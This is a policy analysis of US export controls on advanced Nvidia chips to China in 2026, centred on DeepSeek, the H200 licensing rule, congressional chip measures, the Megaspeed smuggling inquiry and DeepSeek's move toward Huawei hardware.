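The third rule in the table may best explain Moolenaar's request about "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek." The H200 rule already limits the transfer of model weights when the buyer rents out computing power. BIS could extend that limit to every Chinese buyer, including labs that use the chips only for their own research, though Moolenaar did not explicitly propose this. DeepSeek would then have to choose between buying H200s and publishing its models. BIS could monitor public releases more easily than secret transfers, but it would have trouble proving which chips had trained a model. The limit would also deprive American companies of free models they use.

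If the State Department official was right about DeepSeek, strict enforcement looks more useful. A company that knowingly provides services to PLA research institutions may well count as a military end user, and BIS could refuse it H200s on that ground. But that would also mean American intelligence can sometimes identify a military supplier, which contradicts Moolenaar's claim that nobody can tell the difference.

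Certification is also meant to keep the chips themselves out of military computers, a purpose the DeepSeek case doesn't illustrate. The PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s would be a better example for Moolenaar's first recommendation, because a civilian reseller with a licence could have passed the chips on to it.

### Whether violations are inevitable

Moolenaar goes further in his first recommendation, writing that sales to apparently non-military users in China "will inevitably result in a violation" of the restrictions on military use. One case can't establish this, and DeepSeek is not an example of such a violation. Moolenaar does not say that DeepSeek gave the PLA access to its chips, and a military unit that downloads a public model would not seem to break the H200 rule's conditions.

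DeepSeek is also an unusual customer. The committee investigated it because R1 had made it famous, and an army is most likely to try a model that is famous and free. Moolenaar does not say how many of Nvidia's Chinese customers had supplied the PLA with chips or computing power, which one would need to know to estimate the risk from ordinary buyers.

A weaker reading of "inevitably" is easier to defend. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 100 Chinese companies buy H200s and each has a 2% chance of giving a military user access. If these risks are independent, the chance that all 100 comply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 87%. With a 5% risk per company, it is more than 99%. At least one violation can therefore be nearly certain even when most buyers keep their promises. That would justify inspections and penalties. Whether it would justify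 stopping all sales depends on how many chips the PLA would get and what it could do with them.

Moolenaar did not cite the best public evidence for his fourth step, which is CSET's finding that most of the PLA's repeat AI contractors are civilian firms reporting no state ownership. But CSET identified these firms from procurement records, so an exporter or official who looked at their contracts might recognize them as military suppliers.

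In November 2026, two senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, wrote to Lutnick that his department had approved sales to Chinese companies with government and military ties. They said in the letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), that some were "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If so, Moolenaar was right to doubt the certifications, but the problem was more ordinary than the one he described, because officials could have caught these buyers by sending someone to the addresses.

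## H200 sales and export enforcement from February to December 2026

Moolenaar had asked Lutnick for guidance that would keep H200s from Chinese military users, and for a briefing by February 13 on how the Commerce Department would enforce the new rule. At a hearing on February 10, Lutnick said that Nvidia had to accept the detailed, non-negotiable licence terms that his department had worked out with the State Department, according to Lahiri's *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls* (2026).

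Nvidia had reportedly not yet agreed to conditions meant to keep the chips from China's military, although it had just said that the Chinese military would be foolish to depend on American technology. The H200 rule makes Nvidia vouch for people it doesn't deal with directly, such as the customers of a Chinese cloud company, and it could face penalties if its assurances turned out to be false. That risk may have worried Nvidia more than losing military customers.

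Lutnick's answer was firm but did not give Moolenaar the guidance he wanted. Licence terms bind the licence holder, and BIS normally keeps them confidential. With public guidance, every exporter would have known which signs of a military connection to look for in a Chinese buyer.

Commerce officials may have briefed Moolenaar privately, as departments often do when a committee chairman asks. His August 6 letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, does not show whether they did. Moolenaar thanked Kessler for other guidance and asked for a new briefing, but did not mention DeepSeek, the H200 or his January requests (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

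### China's approval of H200 purchases

For each sale, Nvidia needed an American licence and the buyer needed Beijing's consent to import the chips. In mid-January, Chinese customs was turning H200s away. But by February 11, China's industry ministries had reportedly approved a first batch for three large internet companies, while the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was still settling the terms.

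Chinese companies wanted more H200s than the two governments were allowing. Lahiri writes that their orders far exceeded Nvidia's stock and that Nvidia pressed its manufacturer, TSMC, to make more. Some AI companies turned to the black market, where resellers reported a 50% premium on servers with eight H200s. Others bought slower Chinese chips.

Moolenaar was willing to see enforcement stop H200 exports altogether, but companies that buy smuggled servers make no promises about military users and admit no inspectors. Stricter licensing would therefore keep chips from the PLA only if the government also acted against smuggling. Smuggled chips sold at a premium, which suggests they were scarce, so the black market probably could not have replaced licensed sales as large as the quota, which CNAS put at about 850,000 H200s.

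### The BIS guidance of May 31

BIS issued guidance on May 31, but it concerned where a buyer is headquartered rather than whether it serves the military. The guidance covered companies headquartered in Macau or in country group D:5, a BIS list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. These companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they take delivery. Without that requirement, a Chinese company could have an overseas subsidiary buy chips that the parent could not.

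The requirement dates from the 2023 rule, but later events had put it in doubt. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader worldwide licensing system, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that this suspension had let Chinese firms buy high-end components without a licence for over a year.

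Moolenaar described the same guidance more favourably, as a clarification. That would mean the licence requirement had applied all along, so BIS could penalize a supplier that had sold advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary without one. If the requirement had lapsed, such sales were legal and BIS could only block future ones.

In his August letter, Moolenaar asked Kessler to clear up a similar doubt about a rule for chip factories. He pointed to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer he called a front for Huawei. TSMC made about $500 million of wafers for Sophgo, and Moolenaar wrote that Huawei obtained millions of restricted dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) this way. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

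The government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule requires a factory to presume that any chip made with 16-nanometre technology or finer is a restricted AI chip, unless one of several exceptions applies. A customer can no longer get around the controls just by falsely describing its product to the factory.

This presumption of guilt is a more practical answer to deceptive customers than anything in the January letter, which asked the government to enforce a rule that relies on exporters' judgment of their buyers.

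Moolenaar asked for the new briefing by August 31. He asked about the chip factories and any smuggling caused by confusion about the rule.

### Kessler's "small quantity"

Kessler told Congress on July 14 that Chinese companies had bought H200s. According to FDD, he said "a small quantity of chips" had gone to China and Hong Kong but gave no number. BIS had screened the buyers for national security risks and refused some orders. Buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of purchase. Kessler did not explain how the screening worked or say whether any inspection had taken place, and he did not rule out further sales.

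Inspections could fill an important gap in the H200 rule, which otherwise relies largely on what the buyer reports. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. Finding out who uses the chips over a network is harder and requires access to the operator's customer accounts. Inspections would also achieve little if the Chinese government refused to let American officials in, or delayed a visit until the operator had hidden any violations.

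"Small" could mean 8,500 chips, which is one per cent of the estimated quota and enough for four clusters of the size that trained DeepSeek-V3. It could also mean a few servers, which would be plenty for the PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s. FDD warned that the Chinese military might use each chip directly, but it gave no example of a licensed H200 reaching a military user.

Kessler also said there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences BIS had approved. This suggests that strict licensing was not the main reason for the low sales. Beijing's rationing probably held up chips after approval, and Nvidia's objections to the licence terms and the memory shortage may also have contributed.

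In November, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that licensed shipments had stopped. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in early December that the company had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Moolenaar had written that he would accept an end to H200 exports if strict enforcement led to one. The exports ended, at least for a time, but the public evidence does not show that enforcement was the reason.

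### Whether DeepSeek was an approved buyer

FDD lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among the companies that the Chinese government had reportedly allowed to buy H200s. Nvidia also needed an American licence to sell them the chips. FDD does not name any of the buyers in its account of Kessler's testimony, so that account does not show whether the United States had approved a sale to DeepSeek.

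The H200 rule did not automatically exclude DeepSeek. An interagency committee had approved adding the company to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off, so BIS could consider an application. If officials believed the State Department's claim that DeepSeek knowingly served the PLA, they could have refused the licence because DeepSeek was a military end user. BIS would have told Nvidia privately of a refusal, so the public could not tell whether BIS had rejected an application for DeepSeek, approved one or never received one.

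### The bills in Congress

Congress had mostly left the H200 decision to the administration in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority for advanced chips, but according to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove it from that year's defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The act's supporters tried again in 2026 to attach measures to the defence bill, this time stronger ones. Congress has passed a version of the bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it useful for passing measures that might fail on their own.

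In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes it as one of three measures on exports to China that lawmakers were adding to the bill. Moolenaar had backed his own bipartisan bill on AI chip controls in late June, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

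The table summarizes the three measures as Faisal described them on December 4, before House Republicans published the final text. The last column describes what each would do in a case like DeepSeek's.

| Measure | Main provisions | Effect in a case like DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; covers remote access to chips abroad | Could keep the best chips from a Chinese lab, but would not stop the PLA from downloading its models |
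| Chip Security Act | Directs Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Could expose smuggled chips; DeepSeek bought its H800s legally |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese machines for making chips | Could slow China's production of chips to replace Nvidia's |

None of the three deals with the kind of help Nvidia gave DeepSeek, but Congress could adapt an idea from the MATCH Act to cover it. In the version Faisal describes, companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. A similar rule could apply to engineers who help a Chinese lab train models on chips it already owns. It would be harder to write, because software advice is easier to give unnoticed than repairs to a bus-sized machine, and much of it is available in public manuals.

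Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the defence bill in July in protest at the war in Iran. The following week, on July 22, the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Neither dispute was about chips. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Senate's had still cleared only a committee.

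The news about Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending chips to China, then gave the chip measures new momentum. On November 12, Moolenaar and two other House chairmen, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, called on Congress to add all three measures and a fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, to the defence bill, in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the three measures needed from congressional leaders.

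House Republicans published the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on December 8. It did not yet have a bill number, and both chambers still had to vote on it. According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* ("The US will tighten restrictions on chip exports to China", 2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and other countries of concern. It would also limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

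The second provision sets almost the same quota as the January rule, so it tightens controls less than the headline suggests. China could still buy H200s in large numbers if BIS licensed them. The main difference is that BIS can rewrite its own rule, but only Congress could raise a quota set by law. The first provision likewise turns BIS's existing presumption against Blackwell sales into a prohibition.

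The 30-day review could matter more for the H200 than either provision if the final law includes it, because members of Congress would learn about a proposed sale before it happened and could ask who the buyer was. Kessler testified in July, after the chips had been sold.

### The remote-access rule of November 19

Chinese companies can also rent time on American chips in other countries, a gap in export controls that CSET pointed out in 2023. The H200 rule does not close this gap because its limits on remote users apply only to chips that go to Chinese buyers. They do not cover a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips as an ordinary commercial customer.

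BIS addressed this with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS can still revise the rule in response to comments while it is in force.

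The rule controls the chips that provide the computing power, so BIS does not have to treat each hour of rented time as an export. This makes the rule easier to enforce against large operators, who need a steady supply of new Nvidia chips and have a lot to lose. It will probably do less to stop small military users. A PLA laboratory that rents 16 chips through an intermediary uses far too little computing power to stand out, and the data centre may not know who its real customer is.

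The effect could be larger for a lab like DeepSeek. Training V3 took 2,048 chips for eight weeks, and a data centre operator would have trouble overlooking use on that scale. The rule could therefore make it harder to train models of that size on rented chips abroad.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would also put controls on remote access into law. Faisal credits Senator Dave McCormick with this part of the bill. The House chairmen wanted the separate Remote Access Security Act for the same purpose.

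### Megaspeed and the Commerce inquiry

Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department investigated, had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a November 11 letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. At $30,000 a chip, the approximate price of an H200, that would be about 160,000 chips. This estimate is crude because prices vary by model, and nobody has shown that most of the chips went to China. But Megaspeed's purchases were evidently far larger than the "very few shipments" that Kessler had described in July.

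The New York Times reported on November 9 that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia intervened. Warren and Coons wrote more cautiously that the department had reportedly transferred the investigation to the Justice Department, and that it was "subsequently altered" after reported contacts between Nvidia and Commerce officials. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

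The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, while BIS mostly imposes fines and withdraws export privileges, so a transfer to Justice is not suspicious in itself and can mean that officials think a case is serious. It would be more troubling if Commerce stopped counting chips in Megaspeed's data centres because a supplier had complained. Warren and Coons asked the government to preserve its records of such counts in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and elsewhere.

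They also asked it to preserve Kessler's August 2025 correspondence with Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and records of a reported call in which Teter raised Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive. Huang later testified that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and that Teter had put the company on a no-ship list. Nvidia therefore already had suspicions of its own when Teter wrote to Kessler two months later. His letters could show whether he shared those suspicions with the government.

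The inquiry attracted attention partly because of a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang told senators that he does not believe she is a Chinese agent and that he never gave her confidential information. Beijing has called the espionage allegations baseless. The published evidence does not establish that the relationship influenced sales to Megaspeed or the government's investigation.

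Critics have also questioned Lutnick's independence, citing his friendship with Huang and his business ties to Chinese companies, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment bank he ran before joining the government, held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock when he was nominated. Banks can hold shares for many reasons, including on behalf of clients, and neither the holding nor the friendship proves that Lutnick protected Nvidia from an investigation.

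Several committees asked for explanations. On November 12, Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford sent a second request for Huang, Teter and Kessler to appear before Congress. Six days later, Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings by December 2, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed* (2026). Moolenaar had urged Commerce at the start of the year to enforce its rules against Nvidia's customers, and by November he and his colleagues were also investigating how Commerce had handled one of those customers.

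### Huang's testimony on December 3

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days after House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He told Scott that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had got advanced Nvidia chips to China. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies.

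Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He testified that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it believed was passing them on to China or would do so (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This claim concerns only what Nvidia believed when it made a sale, so it could be true even if a customer then sent every chip to China. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

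The Megaspeed case shows how Nvidia's checks worked in practice. When Nvidia's staff visited one of Megaspeed's data centres, the company would not let them look at some servers that were still in their boxes. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. The inspection worked as it should, but if the $4.8 billion figure is right, Megaspeed had by then been buying an average of about $400 million of chips a month for a year.

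Moolenaar thought Nvidia could not have foreseen DeepSeek's military use, but a request to open some boxes was enough to raise concerns about Megaspeed. Better inspections can therefore catch some of the risks in the chip trade, though not the risk from DeepSeek's downloadable models.

Warren challenged Huang over his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China. Huang said they were not lies because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. The Straits Times reports that he also said he first learned in 2025 that it might be. Whether his statements were misleading depends partly on when he made them, and on whether Nvidia could fairly claim "no evidence" about a customer that keeps inspectors away from unopened boxes.

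In one exchange, Warren asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military access in its export licence applications. According to Mollman, Huang replied that the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Nvidia had made the same argument to reporters in response to Moolenaar's letter.

The argument matters more in a licence application than in a press statement. BIS has to decide whether a particular buyer might give the PLA access to the chips, and a general theory about what a sensible army would do does little to help. The PLA asked for Nvidia chips by name in its tenders. If Nvidia's applications relied heavily on the theory, Moolenaar had good reason to ask Commerce for more detailed guidance.

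Huang offered some new safeguards. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips. On November 30 it announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the software. Faisal writes that it can track processors for US government audits. It might have revealed whether Megaspeed's servers had left their data centres, though smugglers would have good reason to disable it.

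The Senate committee has also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman. Senators could then ask him how many H200s his department let Nvidia sell, who bought them, and whether anyone has inspected the buyers' data centres.

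## DeepSeek's chips and suppliers after the letter

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia chips that Trump kept off limits to China when he allowed H200 sales that same week. Nvidia responded by calling such smuggling far-fetched. A year later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

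By early 2026 DeepSeek was withholding its new model from Nvidia's engineers, so its later progress gives some idea of how much it had needed their help. Its choice of chips shows whether it still needed Nvidia's hardware.

### The Blackwell allegations

Unnamed sources told The Information that the chips first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). They said that after server companies had inspected the equipment there, smugglers took it apart and shipped it to China. A single inspection can't catch smuggling that happens afterwards. Nvidia said it pursues every tip it receives, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

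On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

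The official added a location to the earlier report and lent it the government's authority, but offered nothing that outsiders could check. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips and claim that it had used Huawei's. This makes the allegation hard to test, because finding no traces in a model would be as consistent with it as finding them.

Blackwells in Inner Mongolia would point to a breach of US export controls, but DeepSeek could generally have rented the same chips legally in another country until BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026.

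Chris McGuire told Reuters that companies that break export controls "obviously" can't be expected to obey conditions on military use. If the allegation is true, this is a better argument against trusting H200 buyers than the one in Moolenaar's letter, because a company that knowingly uses smuggled chips has shown how it treats American rules. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, said the smuggling showed how few advanced chips China makes, and that H200s would be a "lifeline".

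### The withholding of V4

DeepSeek did not give Nvidia or its American competitor AMD a copy of V4 before release, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that same week. Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, got the model several weeks early. Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026) called this a break with standard practice and noted that DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond.

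A chipmaker uses early access to get a model running correctly and fast by release day. Its engineers run the model, look for operations that their software lacks or handles slowly, and write new kernels for them. They also check that the answers match those the developer gets. V4 needed more of this work than most models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical paper on the model, explains that different layers store different amounts of data about earlier text. Standard software for running models assumes a more uniform layout, so DeepSeek had to design its own way to manage that memory.

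This work can also happen after release, because V4 is an open-weight model. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers got the smaller version of V4 running on four older AMD accelerators without changing what the model had learned. The model produced about 89 tokens per second for one user and 1,327 in total for 64 users at once.

Better training software frees computing power that the developer can use for experiments or a larger model, whereas better software for running a finished model mainly makes its answers faster and cheaper.

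The two kinds of work overlap in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes many answers and learns from their scores, so generating answers faster speeds up this stage. DeepSeek reports that a new kernel for V4's experts made ordinary use of the model 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and made reinforcement learning and other work that needs quick responses up to 1.96 times as fast.

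Nvidia lost access to a nearly finished model. That doesn't show whether its engineers had helped train it, and nobody has published whether Nvidia's support for DeepSeek continued after May 2025. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, expected little effect on Nvidia and AMD because most companies don't run DeepSeek's models. He suspected that the decision was part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage, but Reuters could not determine DeepSeek's reason. Huawei may have needed the extra weeks more than Nvidia did, though that would not explain why DeepSeek left Nvidia out altogether. DeepLearning.AI, in its article *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, judged that the decision might be "more symbolic than significant".

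### What DeepSeek disclosed about training

For V3, DeepSeek published the type and number of chips and the GPU hours. It gives none of these in the training sections of its V4 paper or in the main text of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its September paper on the next model. The American official had predicted that DeepSeek would claim to have trained on Huawei chips, but it didn't make that claim there.

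DeepSeek's silence about which chips it used to train V4 suggests that at least some were foreign. Training the model entirely on Chinese chips would have been a triumph for both DeepSeek and Huawei, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to boast about it. If it used smuggled chips, it had good reason to keep quiet.

The V4 paper also indicates that DeepSeek wrote at least some of the model's training code for Nvidia hardware. To make training runs exactly repeatable, DeepSeek gave each streaming multiprocessor (Nvidia's term for a processing unit on its chips) its own storage for partial sums during the backward pass, a step that occurs only in training. Huawei's chips have a different layout, with separate cores for matrix operations and other arithmetic. These details do not show whether DeepSeek used Blackwells or its older H800s.

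The published figures allow a rough check on whether DeepSeek needed Blackwells. The table shows estimates based on six operations per active parameter per token, assuming that DeepSeek used the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 and ran them at the same speed.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations | Pre-training time on 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 54 days |
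| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 41 days |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 160 days |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion lookup table | 16 billion (8 billion when reading a prompt) | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 71 days |

V4-Pro, the largest of the three newer models, would have taken over five months to pre-train on the old cluster, or about 33 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek could use. DeepSeek could therefore have pre-trained all three models on chips that were legal when it bought them.

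This doesn't show that the official was wrong, because the estimate leaves out failed experiments and post-training. Post-training has grown a lot since V3, when it took only 5,000 GPU hours. For V4.1, DeepSeek ran millions of isolated test environments at once, where the model practised tasks such as programming. Blackwells would have made all of this faster, even if DeepSeek could have managed without them.

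### Running the models on Huawei's Ascend 950

DeepSeek tested V4's new expert kernel on Nvidia and Huawei chips but at first released only the Nvidia version. On September 30, 2026, it added support for Huawei's Ascend chips to six of its software packages, according to Shan and Patel's SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). One of these packages is DeepEP, the communication library that Nvidia's engineers had contributed to in 2025.

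DeepSeek also uses TileLang, a programming language for writing kernels at a higher level. For V3, it had written some code in PTX, which works only on Nvidia chips. For V4, it moved most of its smaller operations to TileLang, so it has less code to rewrite when it changes suppliers.

DeepSeek also continued to design its models and hardware use together, but for several makers' chips instead of only Nvidia's. For part of V4.1's attention, it chose a widely supported 4-bit number format to suit "as many hardware platforms as possible", although other formats had been more accurate in its experiments. V4.1-Flash also stores only 890 bytes per token in its main memory of earlier text, compared with V3's 70 kilobytes, so chips with less or slower memory can handle long texts more easily.

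On December 1, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950. The company said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). During a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, after which the model produced about 138 tokens per second for each user. The wait was short partly because DeepSeek had most of the input in storage from earlier requests and did not have to process it again.

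DeepSeek did not disclose what share of its total traffic runs on Huawei chips or the number of those chips. The same code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but that doesn't prove DeepSeek owns any, because customers abroad can legally run its models on them.

Figures from the Chinese financial site 中财网 suggest that the Ascend is still well behind. *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) reports that each Ascend card earns 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, against 318.1 yuan on an unnamed comparison platform. The site presents this as a cost advantage, but the figures are for revenue, not cost. At the same prices, they would mean that an Ascend card does only about 37% as much paid work. It could still be the better buy if it costs much less.

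Supply is also a problem. Shan and Patel write that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as lower-grade versions of the chip.

The licence of the released code lets anyone use it, so PLA units with Ascend 950 chips could also run V4.1-Flash faster.

### How close the models are to American ones

In its V4 paper, DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind the best American models. V4-Pro narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in programming contests, with a rating of 3,206 against 3,168. It solved 38.3% of Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60.9%.

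V4.1-Flash shows a similar pattern against two later American models. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | V4.1-Flash | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks needing expert scientific knowledge) | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
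| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, without tools) | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 |

DeepSeek matches the American models on everyday programming but falls well behind on the hardest work. DeepSeek acknowledges that it still trails Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were stronger than the two models in the table.

DeepSeek has not dropped much further behind since it began to shut out Nvidia's engineers, which suggests that they were not essential to its success in 2024. But it may have had other American help. The official who spoke to Reuters said that DeepSeek had probably trained V4 partly by distillation from models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

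### Whether DeepSeek still needs Nvidia

DeepSeek's recent work suggests it could probably have done much of V3's co-design on its own. In 2026 its engineers rebuilt their communication software for Huawei's very different chips. They also dropped V3's limit of sending each token to at most four nodes, and redesigned how they divide work among chips to keep training efficient.

DeepSeek may also have helped Nvidia. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Jensen Huang had visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers technical questions. Lee said they suggested design changes to ease a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips. He gave no date, and 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) guesses that the visit took place around the release of V3. The story is second-hand but plausible, since DeepSeek's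 engineers later published detailed advice on the same problem.

None of this proves that DeepSeek worked alone in 2024. Some of the methods its engineers now use on Huawei's chips may have come from Nvidia's engineers. If so, the help had a lasting benefit that the GPU hours for V3 don't measure, and DeepSeek kept that benefit after it stopped sharing its models.

The case that DeepSeek still depends on Nvidia's hardware is stronger, at least for training. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or perhaps 2027, which implies that it did not yet do so in October 2026. Stock analysts cited in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) describe Huawei's Ascend chips running the finished models, which leaves Nvidia's chips free for training. On this view, Huawei's progress also lets DeepSeek do more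 training with the Nvidia chips it has.

Huawei's chips can do some training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a large Ascend system, adjusting all their parameters. But post-training starts from a pre-trained model, and DeepSeek has not reported pre-training V4 or V4.1 on Ascend chips. For now, it seems most likely that DeepSeek still needs Nvidia's chips but can manage without help from Nvidia's engineers.

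## The request to restrict Chinese AI models in the United States

In his second request, Moolenaar asked OICTS, the Commerce Department's office for foreign information technology, to start work immediately on a rule about the risks of Americans using Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Export controls can't address these risks because they restrict what leaves the country, not what Americans download.

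The Entity List has the same limitation. It restricts what Americans may supply to a company, not what they may download from it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that listing a Chinese lab would effectively cut off American access. But Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and the weights of its newest model were still public in September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

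### The powers of OICTS

OICTS carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019 under a law on economic emergencies. The order lets Commerce block or set conditions on transactions in foreign technology that pose an undue risk to national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) describes the power as covering technology from anyone under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. DeepSeek is covered because it is a Chinese company, whether or not it works for the PLA. "Transactions" include installing and using a product, so a free download could count.

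The office can investigate one company's product, as it did before banning sales of the Russian firm Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024. It can also write a rule for a whole class of products, which is what Moolenaar asked for. Officials usually begin such a rule by asking the public for information. They then publish a draft, take comments, and issue a final version that gives companies time to comply.

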